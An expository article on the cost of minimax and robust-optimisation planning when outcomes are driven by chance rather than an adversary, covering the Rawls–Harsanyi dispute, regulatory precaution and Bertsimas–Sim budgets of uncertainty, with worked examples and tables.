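# The cost of worst-case planning when the environment is benign

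## What worst-case planning assumes about the world

Worst-case planning means choosing the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. Decision theorists call this the minimax rule, or maximin when they count gains instead of losses and choose the plan whose smallest gain is largest. A planner needs only a list of the things that could happen, not their probabilities, which makes the rule attractive when probabilities are hard to estimate. But the planner gives up better results in other cases to protect against an outcome that may be very unlikely. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what produces the outcomes.

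In some situations, chance decides the outcome and the planner knows the odds, as a casino does and a life insurer roughly does. In others, the planner does not know the odds, or knows odds that are going out of date. Sea-level rise over the next century is an example, since experts disagree about the distribution and the distribution itself is shifting. In a third kind of situation, an adversary looks at the plan and picks the outcome that hurts the planner most. An adversary who changes course when the planner does is called adaptive.

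An environment is benign, or stochastic, if chance decides the outcomes, with known or unknown odds, and their distribution does not depend on what the planner does. People can still drown in a benign environment, but nobody is directing the harm at them.

Not knowing the odds is different from facing an opponent, but planners can easily start to treat the two alike. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, grades situations by how much a regulator knows. Under risk, the regulator can put a probability on each outcome. Under bounded uncertainty, the regulator knows only a range for the probability, such as above 10% and below 20%. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the regulator can list the outcomes but cannot attach a probability to any of them. Under ignorance, the regulator cannot even list the outcomes. The regulator knows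 less at each successive grade, but none of the grades assumes an opponent.

### Three rules and a cold store

Suppose the owner of a cold store must decide how to protect the stock against power cuts over the next year. The figures below are invented, in thousands of dollars, and include the cost of both equipment and spoiled stock.

| Plan | No outage (70%) | Short outage (20%) | Long outage (10%) | Expected cost | Largest cost | Largest regret |
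| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No backup | 0 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Generator | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Battery | 4 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

Plan a costs C(a, s) under outcome s, which has probability p(s). Under the expected-cost rule, an owner picks the plan with the smallest sum of p(s) × C(a, s) over all outcomes. Under the minimax rule, on which the statistician Abraham Wald built a theory of statistical decisions, the owner ignores p(s) and picks the plan with the smallest worst-case cost, max C(a, s). Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed a third rule, minimax regret, under which the owner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how much more a plan costs under an outcome than the cheapest plan for that outcome, R(a, s) = C(a, s) − min C(a′, s), where the minimum runs over all plans a′.

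Without the battery, minimax favours the generator over no backup (12 against 20). Expected cost favours no backup (3 against 12), and so does minimax regret (8 against 12), because in hindsight a generator that sits idle all year is a bigger mistake than the spoiled stock. When the battery is included, each rule favours a different plan, with expected cost favouring no backup, minimax the generator, and minimax regret the battery.

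The minimax plan does not always provide the most protection. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a university lecture (Doss-Gollin, 2026), compares three dike heights under low, medium and high sea-level rise. The net benefits in millions of dollars are 9, 2 and −6 for the low dike, 3, 4 and 1 for the medium one, and −2, 3 and 8 for the high one. With equal weight on each future, the high dike has the best average, 3.0. But a worst-case planner counts overspending as a bad outcome and builds the medium dike, because the high one loses money under low sea-level rise.

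The minimax choice also depends heavily on which outcomes the planner lists. If the cold-store owner leaves out the long outage as too far-fetched, the choice moves from the generator to the battery. Calling an outcome too far-fetched to list is a judgement about its probability, so the owner who wanted to do without probabilities has still used one. Doss-Gollin makes much the same point about robustness measures in general.

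### With an opponent and without one

Suppose a saboteur controls the power supply, can see what the owner has bought, and wants the owner to lose as much as possible. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, because whatever one side loses the other gains. The percentages at the top of the table no longer apply, because the saboteur picks the column. The owner will pay 20 without backup, 14 with the battery and 12 with the generator. The largest cost in each row is now what that plan will actually cost, so choosing the plan with the smallest maximum also minimises the owner's bill.

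The owner also loses nothing by moving first. If the saboteur had to commit to a long outage before the owner bought any equipment, the owner's cheapest reply would still be the generator, at 12. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a value, provided the players may pick their moves at random. One side can hold its loss down to that value, and the other can stop it from going any lower. This result supports minimax, but it depends on the game being zero-sum. A thief who wants the stock, and who is more likely to be arrested during a long outage, will not always pick the owner's worst column, so an owner who assumes he will may overpay even when facing a real opponent.

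The worst-case argument for the generator does not apply to ordinary power cuts. The battery's expected cost is $4,000 plus $10,000 times the probability of a long outage, so the generator has the lowest expected cost only if that probability is above 80%. The owner thinks it is 10%. Buying the generator anyway means acting as though someone at the power company were choosing long outages on purpose, and it costs $9,000 more on average than having no backup.

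### Harsanyi against Rawls

The best-known version of this complaint comes from a dispute about justice. The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He called this the original position and used maximin to support his answer. The economist John Harsanyi thought the rule was absurd. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so the maximin chooser stays in New York, however safe the plane and however good the job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, you "could not ever cross a street". He attributes the problem to a failure of continuity, because the decision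 stays the same even as the probability of the bad outcome shrinks towards zero.

Harsanyi also denies that anyone can really do without probabilities. If a person can choose for free between a bet that pays $100 if candidate X wins an election and one that pays $100 if X loses, their choice shows whether they put X's chances above or below one half. He argues that a maximin chooser likewise behaves like someone who gives the worst case a probability of one, or nearly one. In the cold store, any probability over 80% was enough to produce the maximin choice, which is a less extreme assumption but does little to defend the rule.

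Rawls claimed less than this attack suggests. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he says that maximin is not in general a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty. He defends it where three conditions hold together: the chooser has no decent basis for estimating probabilities, cares very little for anything above the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. Crossing a street fails at least the first two conditions, since pedestrians have a fair idea of the danger and care about getting to the other side.

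Rawls also saw the problem of the imaginary enemy. His principles, he writes, are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign that person's place. But people in the original position are not supposed to believe in such an enemy, because they "should not reason from false premises". He also gives a counterexample to maximin in which one option yields 0 or n and the other yields 1/n or 1, depending on circumstances. Maximin favours the second option for every n, and Rawls agrees that this becomes irrational when n is large enough. He answers that real social institutions do not produce payoffs like these. That may be enough for a theory of justice, but a planner facing floods or new technologies cannot assume that such payoffs won't arise.

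Part of the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi over maximin does not apply to planning. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things". Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, attributes the disagreement to rival moral ideals rather than to a technical error on either side.

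The problem of unknown odds does carry over. Harsanyi advises someone with no information to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since the person has no more reason to assume equal odds than any other odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later gave the first condition, missing probabilities, a minor role and rested the case on the other two, the acceptable floor and the intolerable alternatives. This brings him closer to Harsanyi than their tone would suggest. Harsanyi grants that maximin gives sensible results wherever it comes out about the same as maximising expected utility, which is often true for someone to whom gains above the floor are worth almost nothing and losses below it are ruinous. If a loss of $20,000 would bankrupt the cold-store owner and a bill of $12,000 would not, the generator starts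 to look reasonable on both men's terms. So the useful question about a worst-case plan is probably how much the planner gives up above the floor, and how bad things are below it.

### Catastrophes without probabilities

Regulators face the hardest version of the problem, in which the worst case is a catastrophe and nobody has trustworthy odds. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already support eliminating the worst case, because it is either very bad and not improbable or improbable but enormous. In the third, the distribution has fat tails, meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, and it is the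 only one in which a regulator has to abandon expected value.

Maximin is often unnecessary even when probabilities are unknown. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis when the uncertainty is bounded. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should go ahead whatever the probabilities are. The method fails when the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

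For such cases the philosopher Stephen Gardiner has adapted Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle, which Sunstein presents through Gardiner's own example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we have no idea of the odds, B looks right, since the extra $50 matters little next to being shot. But if A has a 99.99999% chance of bringing the $100, it might well be better. Gardiner adds that only credible threats should count, so that the principle doesn't apply to every conceivable one. Deciding which threats are credible takes a rough judgement of probability, like the one the cold-store owner made in striking an outcome off the list. Sunstein worries that removing one worst case can impose large risks and costs elsewhere, forfeit very large benefits (which he calls "miracles"), and create new dangers whose odds are just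 as unknown.

Daniel Farber, another legal scholar, would consider the worst case without letting it decide everything. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly where precaution is expensive, and favours a family of rules called α-maxmin. Under these rules, an official scores each plan by a weighted average of its worst and best plausible cases, with weight α on the worst. In the cold store, having no backup scores best when α is below 0.4, the battery between 0.4 and 0.8, and the generator above 0.8. Farber likes the method because the arithmetic is simple and because officials have to state their pessimism as a number that outsiders can criticise. He does not say what the number should be, which he regards as a value judgement for elected or appointed officials. The method leaves out everything between the extremes,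 although he mentions a variant that includes the better-understood middle cases.

Neither Sunstein nor Farber pays much attention to whether the danger reacts to the precaution. Sunstein lists genetically modified food, nuclear energy, pandemics and terrorism together as problems to which the same reasoning might apply. But terrorists, unlike reactor faults, can study the defences and go around them. The zero-sum argument can therefore give some support to worst-case planning against terrorists, while worst-case planning against reactor faults has to be justified by the stakes and the lack of probabilities.

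### The order of the work

A planner who doubts whether worst-case protection is worthwhile should first measure how much it worsens the expected result. The standard measure in optimisation is the price of robustness, which is the fall in the nominal objective (the result if everything took its expected value) caused by the protection. The planner should then reduce that loss, for instance by guarding against fewer things going wrong at once or by switching to a milder rule such as minimax regret. If the remaining loss is small, the planner can accept it without settling who or what is behind the danger.

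If worst-case planning is still expensive, the planner has to judge whether there is an opponent and estimate the cost of being wrong either way. For the cold store, buying a generator when there is no saboteur wastes 9 thousand dollars on average, which is the premium. Going without backup when there is a saboteur costs 8 thousand more than the generator would have, which is the exposure. Because these figures are so close, the choice between the two plans depends almost entirely on how likely the saboteur is. Finally, the planner revises this judgment as evidence arrives. If the owner installs a battery and the outages then start to run just longer than the battery lasts, the owner should reconsider whether there is a saboteur.

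## Measuring what a worst-case plan costs in a benign world

To measure the performance lost to worst-case planning, a planner scores the worst-case plan and an alternative under the same conditions and takes the difference. The result depends heavily on which alternative and conditions the planner chooses. The price of robustness compares the plans only in the nominal case, while the premium compares them across all possible outcomes. The price of robustness is easier to calculate and often larger.

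### Price of robustness and premium

Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, trace the price of robustness to Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim. Let R be the worst-case plan, N the nominal plan and s₀ the nominal case. With C(a, s) again standing for the cost of plan a under outcome s, the two measures are

price of robustness = C(R, s₀) − C(N, s₀)

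premium = E[C(R, s)] − min E[C(a, s)]

where E is the average over the true distribution and the minimum runs over all plans a. The price of robustness requires no probabilities beyond the expected values, which makes it convenient when data are scarce.

"The expected outage" means little for the cold store, so the nominal case here is a year without outages. In such a year the generator costs $12,000 and having no backup costs nothing, so the price of robustness is $12,000. That is $3,000 more than the premium of $9,000, because outages cost an owner without backup $3,000 on average. The nominal calculation leaves out every bad year, so it makes having no backup look better than it is.

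In general, the premium equals the price of robustness, plus any rise in the worst-case plan's cost between the nominal case and the average, minus the gap between the average cost of the plan that is best on average and the nominal plan's cost in the nominal case. That last gap is often large, while a well-protected plan's cost tends to change little. In a production example from MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, a page in a commercial solver's manual, the nominal plan earns 8,820 if the data are exact. Once small errors in the data force the producer to adjust, the plan's expected profit is 7,843, or 11% less. A robust plan that always earned 8,000 would have a price of robustness of 820 but would earn 157 more than the nominal plan on average.

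*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives a more extreme example, an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, each with an adjustable weight. The antenna had to respond almost uniformly in one band of directions and as little as possible in the others. When the weights are exact, the nominal design has an unwanted response of 0.018. A design with full protection against errors of 0.1% in the weights has 0.110, six times as much. But in 100 simulated antennas with random errors of up to 0.1% in the weights, the nominal design's unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536. The protected design's response stayed at about 0.110.

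A third design, which guards against likely combinations of errors and ignores the very unlikely ones, achieved about 0.065 under the same errors. It is a better comparison for the fully protected antenna than the nominal design, because an engineer could build it and get that result. The fully protected antenna performs 0.045 worse than this design, about half the 0.092 loss implied by the price of robustness.

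To calculate a premium, the planner needs a probability distribution and a way to test each plan against it. Kilb, Bienstock and Newman (2026) demonstrate a suitable method for typhoon relief in *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization*. They first choose where to store supplies, assuming the storm will follow its most likely track. Then they keep those stocks fixed and solve the delivery problem again for each of five possible landfalls, letting trucks and destinations change. For each landfall they record how long the deliveries take and how much demand goes unmet, and they average the results using the forecast probabilities. A planner could test a worst-case plan and its rivals on the same five landfalls and subtract their averages to get the premium.

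### Soyster's full protection

The antenna design with full protection follows a method that Allen Soyster published in 1973. Soyster's method lets every uncertain number in a problem take its most damaging value at the same time. Suppose a constraint says that the sum of aⱼxⱼ must not exceed b, and each coefficient aⱼ can be off by up to δⱼ in either direction. The worst error always pushes the sum upwards, whatever the sign of xⱼ, so the protected constraint is

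Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

This is still a linear problem, which a computer can solve about as easily as the original. The planner has less room under the limit b, because every uncertain quantity in the plan uses up some of it.

Suppose a lorry can carry 10,000 kg and its crates weigh between 90 and 110 kg, with an average of 100 kg. The nominal plan uses the average weight, so it loads 100 crates and overloads the lorry about half the time. Soyster's plan assumes that every crate weighs 110 kg and loads 90. If the weights vary independently and evenly over the range, a lorry with 98 crates will be too heavy less than once in 4,000 trips. The price of robustness is 10 crates a trip, measured against the nominal plan. A haulier who accepts one overload in 4,000 trips could load 98 crates, and so would carry 8 fewer crates a trip with Soyster's plan.

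Almost all of those 8 crates are given up to guard against dozens of crates being heavy together, which almost never happens when the errors are independent. The budget of uncertainty, covered in the next section, limits how many crates the plan assumes can be heavy at once. But the smaller margin is safe only if the errors are independent. If one faulty scale weighed all the crates and reads 10% low, they are all heavy together and Soyster's 90 is the right number.

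### When the worst-case plan costs at most twice as much

Soyster's plan fixes every decision in advance, but many planners can make some decisions after they learn more. In 2010 Dimitris Bertsimas and Vineet Goyal compared a fixed worst-case plan with the best adaptable plan, which leaves some decisions until the planner knows the requirements, such as demand. They proved that the fixed plan costs at most twice the expected cost of the best adaptable plan if the uncertainty affects only the requirements (the right-hand side of the constraints) and is symmetric. Symmetric means that each possible set of requirements has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of the average.

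Requirements cannot be negative, so none can be more than twice its average, because its mirror image would then be below zero. Averaging the best adaptable plan's later decisions over all outcomes gives a plan that meets the average requirements, because the constraints are linear, and its cost is the adaptable plan's expected cost. Doubling every quantity in this averaged plan gives a fixed plan that meets twice the average requirements, and therefore every possible requirement, at twice the cost. The best fixed robust plan costs no more than that.

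The bound is exact for a single product. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units and each unit costs 1, a planner who must always meet demand pays 100 when ordering in advance, but only 50 on average when ordering after seeing the demand.

Without symmetry, the cost ratio has no upper limit. Suppose demand is 100 in one year out of 100 and zero in the others. The advance order still costs 100 every year, while the planner who waits pays 1 on average. If the bad year comes once in a thousand years, the ratio is 1,000. Bertsimas and Goyal also show that the ratio can grow without limit even under symmetry when costs are uncertain as well as requirements. Floods and other rare disasters look much more like the asymmetric example than the symmetric one, so the factor of two is of little use to planners in those fields.

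The fixed worst-case planner has two disadvantages in this comparison, because it ignores the odds and has to decide early. If the planner must always meet demand, deciding early accounts for the whole gap, because anyone ordering in advance has to order 100 in both examples, even if they know the odds perfectly. Allowing the planner to run short, at a cost of 3 per missing unit, separates the two effects. The average yearly costs are then as follows.

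| Plan | Demand even between 0 and 100 | Demand of 100 in one year out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order 100 in advance (worst-case plan) | 100 | 100 |
| Order the expected demand in advance (nominal plan) | 87.5 | 4.0 |
| Order the best amount in advance, given the odds | 83.3 | 3 |
| Order after seeing the demand | 50 | 1 |

With even demand, the worst-case planner pays 50 more than someone who can wait. Using the odds and ordering 67 units would save about 17 of that, which is the premium. The other 33 is the value of waiting, which better forecasts of the odds cannot recover. With rare demand, the gap is 99, of which 97 comes from ignoring the odds and only 2 from deciding early.

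The table also shows why the price of robustness is misleading. With even demand, the nominal plan has a predicted cost of 50, so the price of robustness is 50, three times the premium. The plan's actual cost is 87.5, because demand often exceeds the 50 units it provides.

*Adjustability in Robust Linear Optimization* calls the timing effect "adjustability" and defines it as the difference in the objective between making decisions before the uncertainty resolves and making them afterwards. Schwientek's group, with researchers from the Fraunhofer institute for industrial mathematics and the chemical company BASF, accounts for it when designing chemical plants. Engineers have to fix the equipment before they know the true properties of the materials, but they can change settings such as a reactor's temperature later.

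They first find the equipment that performs best under worst-case conditions, then keep that equipment and optimise the settings again for nominal conditions. The price of robustness is how much worse this plant then performs than one designed for nominal conditions from the start. Without the second step, the comparison would be between the robust plant in the worst case and the nominal plant in nominal conditions, and the price would include losses that operators can avoid by adjusting the settings. Because the plants serve several aims, such as quality, cost and environmental impact, the group reports a separate price for each.

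### How small errors ruin optimal plans

The price of robustness does not include the nominal plan's own cost. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studies 90 linear programmes, which are optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. They come from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test solvers.

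Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had no record of how accurate the data were, so they judged by the form of each coefficient. They treated simple fractions as exact, along with every coefficient in an equality constraint. They treated numbers like 8.598819 as uncertain because these probably came from measuring some industrial process. They solved each of the 90 problems with a standard solver, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the optimal plan still satisfied the constraints. In 13 problems, the plan broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount.

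They then computed robust plans for the problems whose original plans had failed. Soyster's full protection and a milder version, which discounts unlikely combinations of errors, gave similar results. Protecting the plans against errors of 0.1%, ten times as large as those that had caused the failures, never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

The study's sorting of coefficients into exact and uncertain was a guess, and 77 of the 90 plans did not fail so badly. The small loss from protection also depends on the errors being small. On some NETLIB problems, full protection worsens the objective by about four times the percentage of error it covers, so protection against 5% errors could worsen it by about 20%. Still, the result undermines the idea that a planner in a benign world can safely use the nominal optimum, because a 1% loss in the nominal objective replaced plans that failed with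 plans that worked.

The NETLIB problem PILOT4 shows how small data errors can make an optimal plan infeasible. It has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a sum of about two dozen terms to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, a single term contributes about −53,700, and other large terms offset it to leave a small total. An error of 0.1% in that term's coefficient changes the sum by about 54, more than twice the required total. When every uncertain coefficient can be off by 0.1%, the worst shortfall is 450% of the requirement. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 paper gives 0.01% for this example, but the size of the terms is consistent with 0.1%.) With random errors, the shortfall still exceeds 150% of the requirement with probability 0.18.

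The antenna fails in the same way. If errors of 0.1% in the weights can produce an unwanted response of 536, the rings' separate contributions in that direction must have magnitudes that total more than 500,000. They cancel to less than 0.02 only when every weight is exactly right. The solver chooses this design because the model treats the weights as exact and so doesn't penalize huge terms that cancel.

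Optimisation systematically produces plans that small errors can break, even without an opponent. The best plan for a linear problem normally lies where several constraints are tight, because any slack could be used to improve the objective. A tight constraint has no margin, so an error that is equally likely to go either way will break it half the time. With ten tight constraints and independent errors, the chance that all of them hold is about one in a thousand.

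Optimisation also tends to pick options whose errors make them look better than they are. Suppose ten suppliers would all really cost 100, and the buyer's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 92 on average, so a buyer who picks it expects to save about 8 but saves nothing. This happens even though nobody misled the buyer and the errors were random, because choosing the lowest estimate tends to select a supplier whose cost was underestimated.

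This can make a benign environment look hostile, because results keep falling short of the plan. The right response is a margin that matches the size of the errors. In the NETLIB problems that margin was a fraction of a percent, far less than a planner would want if an adversary were choosing the errors from a wide range. The problem still motivates the field. *PyROS Pyomo RO Solver* (2026), which presents robust optimisation software, starts from the observation that tiny deviations in the data can make a nominal optimum unusable.

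### When protection is cheap and when it is expensive

Protecting against the worst case sacrifices little performance when many plans are nearly as good as the best one and some of them tolerate errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found an example in the design of a truss, a frame of thin bars, that had to hold up one main load. The nominal truss, designed for the main load alone, bends 17 times as far as it should under a stray load 1% as large. A truss designed to withstand stray loads of up to 10% bends 0.24% more under the main load, because the solver can shift a little material into bracing. In the worst case within that range, this truss bends hardly any further than under the main load, while the nominal truss bends more than 3,000 times as far.

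*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2011) comes close to measuring a premium directly by comparing robust plans with the best plan for a known distribution. It builds portfolios from ten stock and bond indices, using 300 monthly returns from 1981 onwards, and compares them on expected return and the probability of losing money. Computing eight exact portfolios from the known distribution took 5.2 hours. The robust method replaced the probabilities with a set of returns the portfolio had to withstand, and computed 600 portfolios in under ten minutes. For two of the three kinds of set, the exact portfolios reduced the probability of a loss by around 2–3% at most compared with the robust ones. The third kind, which used a budget of uncertainty, gave clearly more conservative portfolios.

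They then changed every return at random by up to 1%, to imitate a future that differs slightly from the past. The exact plans' lead shrank, and in several cases they did worse than the robust ones, with the probability of a loss rising by as much as 5–6%. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust approach beat the exact plan at every level of return, and the budget version barely changed. This was a single random trial, though the survey describes the results as typical. The results suggest that a premium calculated from an estimated distribution will often be too high, because the plan used for comparison relies on odds that no real planner knows so precisely.

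Protection becomes expensive when it means paying every year for a reserve that is useful in very few, such as one held for demand that comes once in a hundred years. Reallocation can't avoid this cost, because the reserve has no other use and the planner has no time to buy it later. Schwientek's chemical plants are in a better position because their operators can correct for part of the uncertainty once the plants are running.

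Kilb and colleagues apply both kinds of planning to one relief operation, for Typhoon Noru in 2022. They plan the long-distance shipment by probabilities, because forecasters supply these and refine them as the storm approaches, but they plan the final deliveries for the worst case, because nobody can say which roads will be passable. Their method starts from a routing plan that ignores the risk, finds the roads that carry the most supplies, raises the penalty for using them, and repeats, so that the deliveries spread over more routes. The price of robustness is the extra delivery time when all the roads turn out to be open, and it should be small wherever the alternative roads are nearly as short.

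They describe both storms and human attacks as adversarial disruptions. But a typhoon's path doesn't depend on traffic, so spreading deliveries across roads protects against a storm only to the extent that the busy roads are also the exposed ones. If an attacker is watching the convoys, heavy traffic on a road is itself a reason to expect an attack there.

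## Setting a budget of uncertainty

Soyster's plan for the lorry carries only 90 crates because it allows for every crate being heavy on the same trip. With a budget of uncertainty, the planner picks a number, Γ (gamma), and protects the plan against any Γ of the uncertain quantities taking their worst values at the same time. Setting Γ to zero gives the nominal plan, and setting it to the number of uncertain quantities gives Soyster's full protection.

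*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) set out the budget-of-uncertainty method for linear problems, and planners still use it. In *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026), Γ is the number of a retailer's products whose demand can be at its worst at the same time. *Integrating Hydrogen into Ontario's Energy Hub* (2026) gives each protected constraint its own Γ in a 25-year plan for power, heat and transport. The right value of Γ depends on where the errors come from.

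### The Γ largest deviations

Soyster's protected constraint adds up the possible deviations δⱼ|xⱼ| of all the uncertain coefficients. Bertsimas and Sim add up only the Γ largest. They write this total as β(x, Γ), and the protected constraint becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b

The plan then stays feasible whichever Γ coefficients turn out wrong, because no group of Γ deviations can use up more slack than the Γ largest deviations.

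Each crate on the lorry can weigh up to 10 kg more than average, so β is 10Γ kg. If every crate weighs the average, a load of 98 leaves 200 kg spare, which is enough for any 20 of them to be 10 kg heavier. Loading 98 crates therefore amounts to setting Γ at 20. Γ can also be a fraction. Setting it at 33.9 allows for 33 coefficients deviating by their maximum and one more deviating by 90% of its maximum.

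### Keeping the problem linear

A solver cannot check every possible group of coefficients. There are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose 34 coefficients out of 200. Bertsimas and Sim avoid the list by treating the choice of the worst group as a small linear problem of its own. For a fixed plan x, it is

maximise Σ δⱼ|xⱼ|zⱼ, with Σ zⱼ ≤ Γ and every zⱼ between 0 and 1

The best solution sets zⱼ to 1 for the Γ largest deviations and to 0 for the others, so its value is β(x, Γ). Every linear maximisation has a partner, its dual, which is a minimisation with the same best value. Here the dual is

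minimise Γλ + Σ pⱼ, with λ + pⱼ ≥ δⱼ|xⱼ| for every j, and λ and every pⱼ at least 0

Here λ is a threshold, and pⱼ is the amount by which a deviation exceeds it. Suppose the deviations are 8, 5, 3 and 1, and Γ is 2, so β is 8 + 5 = 13. With λ = 3, the excesses are 5 and 2, and the total is 2 × 3 + 7 = 13. With λ = 1 the total is 15, and with λ = 8 it is 16. No choice of λ can give less than 13, because any two deviations add up to at most 2λ plus their own excesses, and the formula counts every excess.

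This is why the planner can put the dual's formula straight into the constraint:

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b

If any λ and pⱼ satisfy the new constraint, the true protection term must fit as well, because it is never larger than the value they give. Conversely, if a plan is protected, the best λ and pⱼ will satisfy it. Adding a variable yⱼ for each decision, with −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, removes the absolute values. The problem is still linear, with one extra λ for each protected constraint and one extra pⱼ for each uncertain coefficient. The planner can still require whole-number decisions, such as whether to load a crate on the lorry.

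The threshold λ also helps in choosing Γ. Bertsimas and Sim show that a small increase in Γ lowers the objective at a rate of λ times the constraint's shadow price, which is the gain in the objective from one more unit of b. A planner with many constraints can use this to see where extra protection lowers the objective least. For the lorry, λ is 10 kg, so each extra unit of Γ reduces the load by a tenth of a crate.

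For yes-or-no decisions with uncertain costs, such as which roads to take, the calculation is simpler still. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 8* explains that the best threshold is always either zero or one of the maximum cost overruns. The planner can solve an ordinary problem with adjusted costs for each of these values, at most n + 1 problems for n uncertain costs, and keep the best answer. By contrast, finding the path with the lowest worst-case cost across just two listed sets of road costs is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

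### The chance that more than Γ go wrong

The guarantee for up to Γ changes requires no assumptions about probabilities. Bertsimas and Sim also prove that the plan will probably hold when more than Γ coefficients change, if the errors are independent, stay within their ranges and are symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is as likely to help as to hurt. The planner needs to know nothing else about the distribution.

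The proof scales each error to a number ηⱼ between −1 and 1. The constraint can fail only if a weighted sum of these numbers reaches Γ. The weights are 1 for the coefficients in the protected group and at most 1 for the others, because the others have smaller deviations. For any positive number θ, Markov's inequality caps the probability that a sum reaches Γ at the average of exp(θ × sum) divided by exp(θΓ). Independence splits that average into one factor for each coefficient, and symmetry keeps each factor below exp(θ²/2). With n uncertain coefficients, the probability is therefore at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). Setting θ = Γ/n makes this as small as possible and gives

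probability of violation ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n)

This is simple but loose. The worst symmetric distribution puts every error at one end of its range or the other with equal probability, like a coin toss, and counting coin tosses gives a tighter bound. For large n it is close to

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. To keep the risk below 1%, the planner needs Γ of about 1 + 2.33√n. Bertsimas and Sim calculate these values for a 1% risk:

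| Uncertain coefficients in the constraint | Γ from the simple bound | Γ from the tighter bound | Share of coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

The share falls because independent errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of n, while the margin for full protection grows with n itself. With only five coefficients there is little cancelling. Protecting against four of them leaves a bound of about 11% on the probability of violating the constraint, so the planner has to protect against all five.

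The 1% risk applies to each constraint separately. A plan with 100 constraints, each failing independently 1% of the time, breaks at least one 63% of the time. To keep the whole plan's risk below 1%, the planner could allow each constraint a 0.01% risk, which raises Γ from 34 to about 54 for a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients.

### Using what the planner knows about the errors

The tighter bound holds for every symmetric distribution, so it often overstates the risk for the actual one. For 98 crates and Γ = 20, the bound is 2.7%, but the actual risk is below 0.025% if the weights are spread evenly over their range. A haulier who wants a risk below 1% should load 97 crates if he knows only that the errors are symmetric, but can load 98 if he knows the weights are spread evenly.

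A planner who has a distribution can estimate the actual risk by simulation. *Robust/Robustness Knapsack*, a worked example for the Python optimisation package RSOME, packs a bag from 50 items with uncertain weights. It solves the problem for budgets from 1 to 5, then draws 20,000 random sets of weights and counts how often each packing is too heavy. The bound would require a budget above 17 for a 1% risk. The example can use much smaller budgets because it draws the errors evenly from their ranges, which makes extreme errors rarer than in the coin-toss case.

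The bounds above do not apply when errors are asymmetric, as with costs that often overrun and rarely come in below the estimate, but the planner can set Γ from the overrun rate. In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, a planner chooses the cheapest 100 of 200 items, each with a 20% chance of costing more than its listed price. About 20 of the 100 chosen items will overrun, and more than 30 will overrun less than 1% of the time, so Γ = 30 is a natural choice. In the lecture's results, that budget raises the listed cost of the selection by 2.7% and reduces the standard deviation of the total cost by 9%. Full protection raises the listed cost by 20% and reduces the standard deviation by 32%. The listed cost leaves out the overruns, which are smaller for the protected selections, so these percentages exaggerate the loss in expected cost.

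### Three experiments

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, a portfolio problem and PILOT4, the NETLIB problem whose optimal plan fails under tiny data errors. In the knapsack problem, a planner chooses from 200 items to fill a cargo hold that can carry 4,000 units of weight. The items weigh between 20 and 29 units and are worth between 16 and 77. Each weight can be off by 10%, independently of the others.

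| Γ | Bound on the risk of overloading | Value of the cargo | Loss of value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5,592 | none |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
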